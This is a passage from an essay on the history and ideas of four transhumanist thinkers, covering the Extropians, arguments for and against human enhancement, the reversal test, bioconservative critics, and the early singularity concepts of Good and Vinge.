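# Max More, Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg and Ray Kurzweil on enhancement, existential risk and the singularity

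## Who were these four thinkers, and where did their ideas meet?

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological constraints such as ageing and limited intelligence. Its modern form dates from the late 1980s, when two students in California started a magazine about it. Four of its writers have since reached a much wider audience. Max More, a British philosopher, wrote the movement's first full set of principles. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, directed a research institute at Oxford for almost two decades. Anders Sandberg, also from Sweden, trained as a neuroscientist and worked with Bostrom at Oxford. Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor who also writes popular forecasts.

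They have written about human enhancement, existential risk and the singularity. Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise a person's capacities above the healthy norm, rather than to cure disease. "Existential risk" is Bostrom's term for a risk that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The singularity is a predicted period of technological change so fast or deep that it transforms human life. These subjects are connected because anyone who expects technology to remake human beings within a lifetime has reason to ask what else it might do to them.

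### The basic ideas and where they came from

A posthuman is a being whose capacities far exceed those of present humans. Bostrom emphasizes intellect, health and lifespan. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, Max More adds emotions more to one's liking and the freedom to choose one's bodily form. He objects to critics who call this a longing for perfection. He wants improvement without an end point, and he expects posthumans to face risks and conflicts of their own.

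Two technologies that nobody has yet built recur in these hopes. The first is molecular nanotechnology, the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal in *Engines of Creation* (1986) to build objects atom by atom with programmable machines. Such machines could in principle turn coal into diamond and clear tumours from healthy tissue. Bostrom (2005) points out in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that they could also produce vast arsenals very quickly. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued against Drexler that non-biological assemblers of this kind are impossible. Bostrom, a sympathiser, judged in 2005 that no published technical critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning, but he conceded that the difficulty and timing of the technology were very hard to predict.

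Uploading means moving a human mind onto a computer. Bostrom describes three steps. The first is to scan a brain in enough detail, perhaps by feeding thin slices of it to automated microscopes. The second is to reconstruct the network of neurons from the scan and add computational models of how each type of neuron behaves. The third is to run the result on a powerful computer. If this worked, the mind would continue as software, with its memories, in a robot body or a virtual world. Transhumanists disagree about whether the original person would survive. According to More, most of them accept some form of functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by their causal role. On that theory, a person whose neurons were replaced one by one with synthetic parts that did the same work might well remain the same person.

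Many of these ideas are older than the movement. In the 1920s the British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal wrote about artificial wombs, mechanised bodies and linked brains. In a 1957 book, the biologist Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" for humanity transcending itself. In the 1960s Robert Ettinger launched cryonics, the practice of preserving the newly dead at very low temperature in the hope that later medicine can revive them. In the same decade the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, taught in New York that humans could evolve beyond their biology.

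Bostrom ties these forerunners to the Enlightenment and its rational humanism, but he was writing the history of a movement he had helped to build. In *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), the political theorists Bell and Taillandier instead start from the First World War and socialism. They note that Haldane and Bernal thought humanity could not transform itself without abolishing capitalism. All three British scientists also advocated eugenics, although they attacked Nazi race science and Haldane thought the mainstream eugenicists' biology obsolete. Bostrom gives a paragraph to the forced sterilisations of the twentieth century and notes that left-leaning progressives shared the worry about the gene pool. But he connects none of his forerunners with eugenics, so someone who read only his history would assume that the eugenicists were other people.

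### *Extropy* and its mailing list

More grew up in England as Max O'Connor and took his new surname as a reminder "always to improve, never to be static". According to José Luis Cordeiro, a former director of More's organisation, More studied philosophy at Oxford before moving to the United States. In 1988, as students at the University of Southern California, he and Tom W. Bell published the first issue of a magazine called *Extropy*. Bell (not the Bell of the academic history) wrote as "Tom Morrow" and coined "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, meaning a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. More later took a doctorate in philosophy and, as he recalls in a comment on the newsletter The Roots of Progress, went on to run the leading cryonics organisation for a decade. His main writings are short: the essay "Transhumanism: Toward a Futurist Philosophy"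 (1990), the successive versions of his principles, and the Proactionary Principle (2004), under which people are presumed free to innovate and must weigh the harms of restricting innovation as well as the harms of allowing it.

The magazine began with 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's website. It covered a wide range of subjects from the start. A 1993 issue, as listed in Neural Archive's *Extropy n.2*, included articles by the roboticist Hans Moravec on "pigs in cyberspace", the programmer Hal Finney on electronic cash as a protection for privacy, and More on self-transformation, as well as a piece on nanocomputers. The magazine published seventeen printed issues before moving to the web in February 1998.

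The Extropy Institute, the first organisation devoted wholly to transhumanism, grew out of it. Bostrom dates the founding to 1992, as does More's *Extropy Institute* (1998), an information message for prospective members. But in Extropy Institute's *Support our future* (2006), the letter that announced its closure, its president Natasha Vita-More put the founding in 1990. The 1998 message is closer to the events and more specific, so 1992 is the better date, though More has elsewhere said that the Institute started an email list in 1991. The two students who ran the magazine may have used the name before they founded the institute.

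The list mattered more than the Institute. Bostrom recalls that many people first met transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s, though he admits that the quality of postings on such lists varied, "putting it mildly". He names Sandberg, Finney and Robin Hanson, later a well-known economist, among the more thoughtful regulars. The Observer's *The Tommorow People* (1995) put Hanson first among the group's thinkers and described his plan for a market in ideas, which would borrow methods from the stock exchange to speed up human thought. In September 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on the danger of AI, posted *History of ExI and Foresight?*, which asked other subscribers how the Extropy Institute and Drexler's Foresight Institute had found their founders, first money and volunteers. He added that they could surely guess why he wanted to know, and he co-founded his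 own institute the following year. In 1996 Bostrom sent the list an email about race, for which he apologised in 2023.

Conferences brought the correspondents together. The first took place in Sunnyvale, California, on 30 April and 1 May 1994. In *PARTY*, Whitaker (1994) invited the extropians to his house the night before, along with the cypherpunks, programmers who promoted cryptography to protect privacy. The third conference, in San Jose in August 1997, drew 165 people, and Drexler gave the keynote.

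Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden, was among those who came from overseas for the conference. He and several compatriots visited More a few days before it began. In a post to the list, More (1997) described a long talk and a walk to the Pacific, and looked forward to matching faces to "long-familiar ideas and writing style". People in this circle usually knew each other's writing before they met. Bostrom, who calls Sandberg a "walking encyclopedia", later worked with him at Oxford. Sandberg's best-known works include a 2001 essay on morphological freedom, the claim that people have a right to alter their own bodies or leave them as they are, and a long 2008 technical report, written with Bostrom, on what uploading, which they called whole brain emulation, would require.

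### From spontaneous order to open society

More published the first version of his principles in 1990 and kept revising them for more than a decade. By January 1996 there were five, and More (1996) presented them in *The Extropian Principles* as attitudes that self-described Extropians shared to varying degrees. Boundless expansion meant seeking more intelligence and an unlimited lifespan, removing political and biological limits, and spreading into the universe. Self-transformation meant continual moral, intellectual and physical improvement through reason and self-experimentation. Dynamic optimism meant expecting success in order to act, which More contrasted with the faith that God or the state will solve our problems. Intelligent technology meant using science to overcome limits that others call natural.

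The fifth principle, spontaneous order, was the political one. A spontaneous order is a pattern that arises from many separate decisions without a designer, as prices do, and the economist Friedrich Hayek had made the idea central to his defence of markets. More wrote that the free market embodies the principle, that it "does not yet exist in a pure form", and that humanity was evolving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards power shared among autonomous agents. He included democracy in that list deliberately. Bell and Taillandier, who studied the magazine and the archives of the list, found that most extropians wanted even less government than a minimal state, with private police, defence and money. Morrow proposed a settlement in international waters. Bostrom's description of these views as having "a clear libertarian flavor" is accurate but understates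 them.

Bostrom, citing a 2003 text, says that More distanced himself from the libertarian element "in later years". But the change was under way by August 1996, when More told the list that he would replace spontaneous order with a principle of self-ownership. He was still undecided two years later, since his August 1998 message to prospective members included both principles. The following month's draft had seven principles, and on 21 October More (1998) announced in *Extropian Principles 3.0* that "Open Society" had replaced "Spontaneous Order".

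The new term, "open society", comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, whose theory of knowledge More also admired. *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More 1998) describes an open society as a framework that allows many social orders, including hierarchical and bureaucratic institutions, as long as people are free to leave them. It excludes theocracies and totalitarian states. More dropped his earlier praise of the free market and his remark about democracy, and instead favoured the rule of law and piecemeal reform. He was making room for other political views while keeping much of his old outlook. In 1996 he had "no use for the technocratic idea of central control" by experts, and in 1998 he kept the sentence but added the word "coercive" before "central control".

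In the 1998 version he also cut a sentence from the passage on optimism. The 1996 text had mentioned that some extropians expected a singularity, an idea that the statistician I. J. Good and the novelist Vernor Vinge had put into circulation.

### The World Transhumanist Association

Bostrom was at the London School of Economics when he and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. Pearce wanted to abolish suffering in people and animals by redesigning the brain. The association was meant to serve transhumanists of all political views and to develop a more mature and academically respectable form of transhumanism, free of the "cultishness" that some critics had seen in earlier gatherings. The critics were probably thinking of customs like those an *Observer* reporter had found among the Extropians, who had their own T-shirts, greeting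 ("Upward and Outward!"), vocabulary, invented surnames, and a handshake that combined a high five with a gesture from *Star Trek*.

Bell and Taillandier confirm the date and the wish for respectability, although they rely partly on what Bostrom and his colleagues wrote at the time. They give more weight to politics than Bostrom does. The founders came from the extropian movement and wanted a transhumanism that left-wing liberals could join. More's revision of his principles later that year was not simply an answer to them, because he had already decided in 1996 to drop spontaneous order.

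The two groups were not entirely separate, either. Bostrom produced the association's Transhumanist FAQ, an attempt to state what its members agreed on, and more than fifty people commented on the drafts. He credits both More and Sandberg with major parts or ideas, so the FAQ brought together the thinking of three of the four men.

Bostrom was teaching at Yale by 2001, and he directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 to 2024. His main works are a 2002 paper that defined existential risk, a 2003 argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, and the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014), about machines far more intelligent than the best human minds in practically every field.

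By 2005 the association had, by his figures, about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. The Extropy Institute closed the next year, and its board declared the mission "essentially completed". Lack of funds may have been a reason, as More later commented that two graduate students with no money had started the institute, before Silicon Valley gave millions to organisations that grew out of the movement. The World Transhumanist Association, which later renamed itself Humanity+, took over as the movement's central body.

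### Kurzweil's separate route

Kurzweil reached similar conclusions largely without the list. Born in 1948 and educated at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he became known for inventions including a machine that reads print aloud to blind people and an electronic synthesizer. His books are for the general public: *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He started from graphs of technological growth rather than from a philosophy of life, as More had. The number of transistors on a chip had grown exponentially for decades, and Bostrom credits Kurzweil with documenting similar growth in several other technologies.

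Kurzweil does not appear among the regulars Bostrom remembers. The movement's records show him as an eminent guest, for instance as one of the keynote speakers the Extropy Institute announced for an online summit in February 2004. He and More have debated the meaning of the singularity, and More's website carries Kurzweil's praise of his "well-grounded science futurism". More's esteem for Kurzweil has limits. He names Kurzweil as the best-known of the transhumanists, "whether or not they apply that term to themselves", who make detailed predictions, but insists that transhumanism needs no such predictions because it is a commitment to certain goals and implies no particular means or schedule.

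## What did they want from human enhancement, and how did they judge its risks?

More, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) with nineteen others. The text, which others have since revised, set out a shared goal of broadening human potential by overcoming ageing and the limits of human thought. Kurzweil was not a co-author, though he hoped for much the same things. But the four men wanted enhancement for different reasons, and this matters in practice because someone who thinks of enhancement as an ideal will set different limits on it from someone who thinks of it as a right.

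### Why change human beings at all?

More's case for enhancement is about how to live. His 1990 essay called transhumanism a group of "philosophies of life", a phrase he later quoted, and he wanted transhumanism to serve some of the purposes of a religion without a god. In 1999, at a conference in Berkeley, he read out a mock letter of complaint, *A Letter to Mother Nature* (More, 2009). He thanked nature for language and foresight, deplored our poor impulse control and "tribalistic, xenophobic urges", and announced seven amendments to the human constitution. People would end compulsory ageing, widen their senses and improve their memory. They would add a "metabrain", a network of sensors and processors to help them notice and adjust their own emotions. They would also take charge of their genes, reshape their motives and stop being purely biological. Each person would decide how far to go.

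In an essay from the 1990s, More, in *From Human to Posthuman*, gave the reasoning. Ageing weakens people just as they acquire some wisdom, and creativity struggles within bounds that evolution happened to set. To anyone who asks why we should not accept our limits, he replied that the questioner sounds "timid, cringing, or self-satisfied", which is an insult rather than an argument. He also claimed that overcoming limits comes naturally to humans. But he later denied that human nature has any claim on our allegiance, and if it has none, the naturalness of the urge to change cannot count in favour of changing. What survives is an ideal of character, partly inspired by Nietzsche, which a contented person can decline without making any mistake. (Bostrom plays down Nietzsche and thinks that transhumanism has at least as much in common with the liberal utilitarian John Stuart Mill.)

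Sandberg argued for a right, which people can leave unused, so he needed no such ideal. He made the case in a Berlin lecture in June 2001 and later published it in More and Vita-More's (2013) anthology. In *Morphological Freedom*, Sandberg (2013) starts from the rights to life and to the pursuit of happiness. He argues that nobody can exercise either without freedom to act, and that this freedom is worth little if other people control one's body, since whoever can threaten the body can dictate the person's choices. So each person has a right to their own body. If someone's happiness requires a bodily change, from dyed hair to a change of sex, the right to freedom covers that change too. Sandberg adds that because thinking happens in the brain, freedom of thought must extend to changes in the brain.

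The last step is the weakest, because a right to keep others away from my body does not obviously include a right to do anything to it, and laws on dangerous drugs assume that it does not. In a later chapter, *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, Sandberg concedes that we cannot judge the right's limits until we say what it is based on. If it is based on autonomy, it does not cover changes that destroy a person's autonomy, and if it is based on people's interests, hardly anyone could claim a right to make themselves permanently less intelligent.

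Morphological freedom is a negative right, so others must not interfere but need not help. It therefore protects refusal as much as change. Sandberg imagines a health official who notices that the state would spend less on curing disabled people than on supporting them. Many would welcome a cure, but others have built a life and a self-image around their condition, and for them a compulsory cure would be an attack. A ban on forced treatment would not be enough, because the official could still brand those who refuse as irresponsible. When a correspondent praised this "right to remain handicapped" in August 2001, Sandberg answered that some self-professed transhumanists had already angered disabled people by not accepting it.

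Gregor Wolbring, a scholar of disability, and Dale Carrico, a critic of transhumanism, find the right to change one's body too weak, since a poor person whom nobody prevents from changing may still have no real choice. Sandberg replies that this is mostly the old quarrel between liberals and social democrats about resources. That is a fair defence of how he defines the right, but it does not make the right more useful to the poor. In 2001 he answered the concern about inequality by arguing that technologies become cheaper relative to wages and spread in less than a generation. This was true of telephones but may not be true of treatments that need years of skilled care.

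The New Atlantis, a journal critical of transhumanism, sees morphological freedom as an attempt to push liberalism to its furthest logical extreme. Sloat, in *Why Morphological Freedom Is a Fantasy*, objects that an absolute freedom over one's own body could endanger future generations. Sandberg's 2001 lecture only partly answers this objection, because he confined his argument to informed, consenting adults and set aside "pre-persons" as a hard case. Embryos cannot consent, so the right gives little guidance on whether parents may alter them.

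Bostrom bases his case for enhancement on what enhanced lives would be like. In "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" (2008), he counts someone as posthuman if their healthy lifespan, intellect or emotional capacity exceeds what any present human could reach without new technology. He claims only that some possible posthuman ways of living would be very good, and that it could be good for many of us to become posthuman. He asks the reader to imagine small improvements, such as a body that stays fit, music that reveals more on each hearing, and a better grasp of mathematics and of other people. Most of us would welcome the early steps, and he sees no reason why the gains should stop at the present human maximum.

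The difficulty is that nobody can examine the later stages of enhancement in advance. In Sandberg's summary, Bostrom answers that some states may have a value we cannot yet see, and that we would want to want them if we understood them properly. On this view, human life covers a tiny part of the possible ways of being, and enhancement is a way to explore the rest. That is a reason to explore, but we still don't know what we would find, and people whose values change along the way may approve of an outcome they would once have hated. Bostrom accepts that someone might not remain the same person through a change that was too great or too sudden, but he thinks they could through gradual change, since children grow into adults with quite different minds.

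Kurzweil thinks enhancement is already under way. In 2004 he and the physician Terry Grossman advised readers to use diet, supplements and tests to stay alive until biotechnology could reprogram the body, and then until nanotechnology could rebuild it. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) describes robots the size of blood cells that would repair tissue from within. Others, in the brain's capillaries, would exchange signals with neurons to create virtual reality and eventually add artificial thought to natural thought. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that the outer layers of the brain will be linked to computers in the cloud in the 2030s. Because each step is small and many begin as treatment, as implants for deafness did, Kurzweil sees no moment at which the human being ends and the machine begins. He also argues that the result would still be human, because humans are the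 species that goes beyond its limitations, but this settles the question by definition. Gradual change is also less reassuring than it sounds, since many small steps can lead to a result that nobody would have chosen.

Sandberg is less enthusiastic about the prospects. In his later chapter he writes that current and foreseeable enhancements do not take anyone beyond the limits of the species, except for new senses, where there is no human range to exceed. For example, Todd Huffman had a magnet implanted in a fingertip and found that he could feel the fields around motors and live cables. Sandberg also lists Kurzweil among thinkers in whose work one can find a duty to approach posthumanity, and he points out that such a duty conflicts with morphological freedom. The duty implies that a person who hesitates is failing the species, even though morphological freedom gives that person the right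 to hesitate.

### The reversal test

Most objections to enhancement predict bad consequences, and predictions of that kind lean heavily on intuition. In a well-known experiment the economist Jack Knetsch gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered each group a swap. About nine in ten of both groups kept what they had. They cannot all have had a prior taste for the object that chance gave them. Psychologists call this preference for the existing state, because it exists, status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspected that it distorts the debate on enhancement and proposed a way to detect it. (Toby Ord, a philosopher, was Bostrom's colleague at Oxford.)

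Suppose a safe and affordable treatment would raise everyone's intelligence by the equivalent of three IQ points. An objector fears that the results would be bad overall, perhaps because cleverer people would be more discontented. Now suppose instead that something in the water lowered everyone's intelligence by three points. Hardly anyone would call that an improvement. The objector therefore believes that a small change in either direction would make things worse, which would make the present average a local optimum. This could be true, but average intelligence might have settled at many values, only a few of which can be optima, and nobody chose the present one for our benefit. The objector needs to explain why it happens to be so well placed. Without an explanation, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

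LessWrong's *Reversal test* applies the same reasoning to lifespan, arguing that people who think longer lives would be bad should either favour shorter ones or explain why the present length is about right. EA Forum's *The reversal test* says the method suits any change from the status quo along a continuous scale.

Bostrom and Ord grant that objectors can often meet the challenge. Evolution may have tuned the trait. The change itself may be burdensome, even if the new state would be better. The risks may be too great. Or an intervention may replace the people who would have existed with different people, so that it benefits nobody in particular. To answer the objection about the burdens of change, they offer a second test, the double reversal test. Suppose a poison enters the water supply and will dull everyone's mind. Doctors offset it with a gene therapy that raises intelligence by exactly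 as much as the poison lowers it, and most people would approve. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and if nobody acts, everyone will become cleverer than before. Anyone who would not damage our brains to prevent this has accepted the higher level of intelligence, and has to explain why it would have been wrong to raise intelligence in the first place.

Bostrom and Ord conclude that the case for cognitive enhancement, judged by its consequences, is very strong. Their reversal test supports the weaker claim that objectors bear the burden of proof, which some may be able to meet. An objector could argue that the present average is a local optimum because schools, jobs and machines have grown up around people as they are. That reply covers the short run, and the double reversal test partly answers it. The reversal test also tells us little about unequal enhancement, because it is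 applied to small changes in a single quantity. Giving thirty points to those who can pay is a different proposal from giving three points to everyone. Nor is the test an answer to people who value existing things for their own sake, since they are not making a mistake about consequences. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this kind of conservatism, arguing that we may reasonably keep something valuable even when we could replace it with something slightly better.

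### Why has evolution not done it already?

Bostrom and Sandberg took the appeal to evolution more seriously in a 2009 chapter. They compared the human body to a very complex machine that a skilled but indifferent engineer has adjusted for ages, and argued that anyone who proposes an improvement should first ask why evolution has not already made it. They thought much opposition to enhancement rests on beliefs about nature's wisdom, even among opponents who know that the natural is not always good, and they wanted to find out where such beliefs are sound.

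An enhancer can give three kinds of good explanation for why evolution has not already produced a proposed enhancement. First, the trade-offs may have changed, because evolution fitted us to a world of scarce food and frequent infection, and most people in rich countries no longer live in one. Second, we may value something other than what evolution selects for, which is leaving more descendants, whether or not that makes anyone happy. Third, evolution may have been unable to produce the enhancement, because it works by small steps that must each be beneficial, and it cannot build with materials such as diamond. If none of these explanations fits, the trait is probably as it is for a reason, and changing it is likely to do harm.

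The gene NR2B shows how the heuristic works. It codes for part of a receptor that brain cells use in forming memories. In 1999 a team led by Joe Tsien gave mice extra copies, and the animals learned faster and remembered longer. Sandberg cited the experiment in his 2001 lecture as a hint of cognitive enhancement to come. Why, then, do mice and people not already have more of this receptor component? Evolution could probably have produced the change, because young brains make more of the component than adult ones, and a mutation that kept production high would be a small step. Perhaps the extra learning uses more energy, in which case plentiful food has changed the trade-off and we could reasonably raise the level. Or perhaps a better memory did not lead to more descendants, and we value it anyway. But there may be a drawback that modern life has not removed, and in 2001 researchers found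 that the altered mice reacted more strongly to lasting pain. Scientists using the heuristic would not have predicted pain in particular, but they would have looked for a drawback before offering the change to anyone.

The heuristic's obvious weakness is that stories about the ancestral environment are easy to invent. An enthusiast can always say that food used to be scarce. The heuristic is much more useful when someone can check the story, for instance by measuring how much energy an altered brain consumes. Even so, it corrects the reversal test, under which opponents of an enhancement must explain why the present level of a trait should be best. With the heuristic, proponents must also explain why that level is not better already. Bostrom co-wrote the papers on both, and Sandberg later concluded that improving on the evolved design is a significant challenge.

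Bostrom and Sandberg were more confident about modest measures. In a separate review of cognitive enhancement, also published in 2009, they counted education, coffee and computers as enhancers alongside drugs, implants and genetic changes, and argued for judging each by its benefits and risks rather than its novelty. They also complained that because regulators license medicines to treat diseases, a drug that helps healthy people think has no natural route to approval. Their broad definition makes enhancement look familiar, perhaps too familiar, since nobody can give up an inherited gene the way a student can give up coffee.

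In 2014 Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much parents could raise a child's intelligence by choosing among embryos on the basis of their genes. They calculated that taking the best of ten might add around eleven IQ points, and the best of a hundred around nineteen. These figures assumed that geneticists would be able to read most of the relevant variation in the embryo's genes. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues used the predictors then available and estimated the gain from a realistic choice at about two and a half points. The case for a dramatic rise in intelligence therefore depended heavily on research that nobody had yet done.

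### Fukuyama, Kass and Sandel

None of this answers the critics who think that enhancement would damage something more basic than health or happiness. Transhumanists call them bioconservatives.

The political theorist Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights rest on a shared human nature. He believed that beneath our differences in strength, beauty and intelligence lies a common essence, which he called Factor X, that entitles everyone to the same basic respect. He asked what rights people would claim if they engineered themselves or their children into something superior, and what rights would be left for everyone else. He added that human traits come as a package, so that without aggression we could not defend ourselves and without jealousy we might not love.

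Bostrom replied that dignity need not depend on an essence. He argued that societies have extended equal standing to people they once excluded, and that nothing prevents humans and posthumans from sharing one moral and legal order. More says that transhumanists typically judge beings by their qualities rather than their species, so creatures with similar levels of sentience and personhood have similar status. This leaves open what happens when the levels differ, which is Fukuyama's worry. If status rises with capacity, posthumans outrank us. To avoid that result, transhumanists need a threshold above which everyone counts equally. Many liberals already accept such a threshold, since they do not give clever people more rights, but they have never had to defend it to someone whose capacities exceed theirs as much as theirs exceed a chimpanzee's.

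Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher who chaired President George W. Bush's council on bioethics, doubted that every moral objection must be stated as an argument. In "The Wisdom of Repugnance" (1997), a paper on cloning, he proposed that disgust sometimes expresses wisdom that people cannot fully articulate through reason. He admitted that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. Bostrom quotes Haldane's related remark that every great invention has struck someone as an insult to a god, and every biological one as "a perversion". If people feel disgust at good and bad innovations alike, they cannot use it to tell which is which, although it may be a reason to look more carefully.

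Kass had a better argument about death. He held that the shortness of life gives it seriousness, and that people who expected to live indefinitely would lose the motivation to love, to achieve and to make way for their children. More calls this an understandable rationalisation, a way of making the best of what was formerly inevitable. He holds that meaning comes from continually making and breaking forms, and that a longer life allows more of this. Kass's view may be a rationalisation, but that does not refute it, since people can rationalise their way to a true belief. A more direct reply would be that people of forty rarely find life empty because they have decades left. Kass could answer that they still know they will die.

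In "The Case against Perfection" (2004), the Harvard political philosopher Michael Sandel objected to the drive to mastery, which he thought blinds us to the giftedness of life, the fact that our talents are not wholly our own doing. He feared that parents who choose their children's traits would lose the humility that comes from accepting a child they did not design, and that we would come to blame parents for every trait they had failed to select. He also feared that solidarity would weaken, because the fortunate share with the unfortunate partly from a sense that their advantages came by luck.

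Max More found worries about humility, responsibility and solidarity "poorly supported" and based on fear of the unknown. That misses the point about solidarity, which is a specific claim, which social scientists could test, about why people support a welfare state. Bostrom argues more strongly that nature's gifts include cancer and dementia, and that we are wise to refuse them. Sandel agrees, because he thinks medicine honours the gift by restoring a natural function, so his objection needs a firm line between cure and enhancement. Sandberg denies that this line exists, because healthy people already receive preventive treatments and the young could also use a therapy for ageing muscles. A blurred boundary can still have clear cases on either side, but his examples do show that a law built on the distinction would face constant challenges. The Swedish government found this when it stopped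 subsidising the impotence drug Viagra because it was "lifestyle medication", and cabinet ministers then ended up deciding on individual exceptions.

### Wiser people and more capable wrongdoers

All four hoped that enhanced people would handle dangerous technologies better, but they gave different reasons, some of them weak. Max More expected enhancement to improve people's character as well as their minds. *The Extropian Creed* quotes his assurance that the extropian version of Nietzsche's overman "will exude benevolence". The sixth amendment in his letter to nature is more useful because it describes a mechanism. People would weaken their emotional need for dogmatic certainty and so find it easier to correct their errors, which would help anyone in charge of a dangerous technology.

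In a survey that Sandberg cites, between 35 and 54 per cent of students were willing to enhance traits such as reflexes, wakefulness and rote memory, but only 13 per cent would enhance their empathy and 9 per cent their kindness. The students did not want to change what they thought of as their real selves. If buyers made the same choices, a free market in enhancement would make people cleverer well before it made them kinder.

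In 2008, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, philosophers who worked with Bostrom's circle at Oxford, argued that cognitive enhancement was dangerous unless moral enhancement kept pace. They reasoned that it is easier to do great harm than great good, and that a single malicious person with enough knowledge could kill very many people. Raising general intelligence would increase the number of people capable of this. Max More allows in general terms that technologies which transform human nature for the better could also do damage, intentionally or not.

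Bostrom leaned towards the opposite view. In *Superintelligence* he thought that cleverer people would reach dangerous inventions sooner but would also have more foresight, and that insight would help more than a few extra years with problems that people must solve before the danger arrives. This is plausible for scientists and officials who want a safe outcome, but it does not address the minority who don't, a gap that Persson and Savulescu had identified. Kurzweil relied on people merging with their machines, since they would then not need to fear the machines as something separate from themselves.

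In his 2001 lecture, Sandberg argued that governments had committed the worst abuses of biomedicine because centralised power spreads its errors over a whole society, whereas the mistakes of individuals "remain on the individual level". That is true of tattoos and implants, but not of a contagious disease built by an individual. More had made a similar argument in *From Human to Posthuman*, where he explained the old myths against presumption as sensible rules for communities on the edge of extinction, which a failed experiment could starve. He inferred that we have outgrown them. But if some new techniques could endanger everyone, humanity is again as vulnerable as those communities were, and the caution of the myths is useful again.

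Bostrom also saw a danger that could arise without anyone doing wrong. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) he imagined a world in which people can copy and redesign minds freely, and the most productive designs multiply. Art, play and perhaps consciousness itself might use up resources without making a mind more productive. Competition would then slowly replace beings who enjoy their lives with beings who only work, even if every step were voluntary. He concluded that preventing this might require global coordination strong enough to restrain the competition. Morphological freedom would offer no protection, since everyone in the scenario is exercising it, and More's distrust of central control would rule out Bostrom's remedy. Although the scenario is speculative and assumes that pleasure and play bring no economic advantage, it shows where Bostrom's reasons for enhancement differed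 most clearly from the politics of the movement he came from.

### What would remain worth doing?

If enhancement went well, technology would cure diseases, do the work and give people whatever kind of mind they wanted. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), written as a week of lectures by a fictional version of himself, is about how people would find purpose in such a world. He first describes shallow redundancy, in which machines take over paid work and people turn to leisure, as the retired and the rich do now. Deep redundancy is worse, because much of our leisure has a practical purpose too. People run to get fit and study to learn things, and these activities would lose their point if a pill could make them fit and a direct change to the brain could give them the knowledge. Some of the work of raising children would also lose its point if machines could do it better than parents.

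Bostrom answers with five layers of defence. Pleasure would remain, and technology could supply more of it than anyone has known. Experience could also have a rich texture, with people taking pleasure in understanding or beauty rather than in blank euphoria. They could pursue activities for the sake of the activities themselves. They could adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they accept rules that forbid carrying the ball to the hole. Some purposes would also survive because they depend on other people. A machine can't keep someone's promise to do a thing in person, and a family may want its own members to honour its dead.

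The first two layers are the most secure, but they would not satisfy someone who wants their life to have a purpose. Artificial purposes are more doubtful. A golfer can quit the game, and a person able to edit their own desires could even make themselves care intensely about golf, which makes the caring look like one more product of the technology. More's account of meaning has the same problem. He located meaning in self-overcoming, but a person who can change at will has nothing left to overcome unless they agree not to use that ability. Bostrom's best answer to Kass therefore concedes that human effort needs constraints, which people in a solved world would have to choose for themselves. Kass would doubt that limits we can lift whenever we like could ever replace unavoidable ones.

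## What did each mean by the singularity, and how have the forecasts fared?

The solved world of *Deep Utopia* depends on machines that can do almost everything better than people. More, Bostrom, Sandberg and Kurzweil all thought such machines were possible, but they disagreed about how suddenly the machines would arrive and how fast the world would change afterwards. They also used the word "singularity" for several different predictions.

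### Good's explosion and Vinge's wall

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or undefined. Bostrom traces the word's use in describing human history to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In 1958 Ulam recalled a conversation with the computing pioneer John von Neumann about technological change so rapid that it seemed to approach a singularity, beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

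I. J. Good supplied the main argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. His argument makes it plausible that a machine better than us at design would improve on our designs, but it doesn't establish how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. If each improvement is smaller and slower than the last, there will be no explosion.

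Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, told a NASA symposium in 1993 that we would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* lists four routes to it. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, a large network might "wake up" together with its users, people might become closely linked with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge expected the change to be very fast, perhaps taking months or days. He also thought we could know nothing about what came after, because we would understand posthumans no better than goldfish understand us.

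According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky sorts writers on the singularity into three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon beyond which prediction fails (Vinge), and the intelligence explosion (Good). These ideas do not fit together easily. Someone who extends a curve to 2045 and describes life after the singularity cannot also hold that life after it is unknowable. Good's explosion doesn't depend on accelerating change, since it could happen after a period of steady technological progress.

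### The 1998 symposium

In 1998 More, Bostrom and Sandberg took part in a symposium on Vinge's essay in *Extropy Online*, the web successor to the extropians' magazine. Their contributions are still available on Robin Hanson's website, in Brin, Hanson and colleagues' *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998). They were all responding to the same text, so their differences are easy to see.

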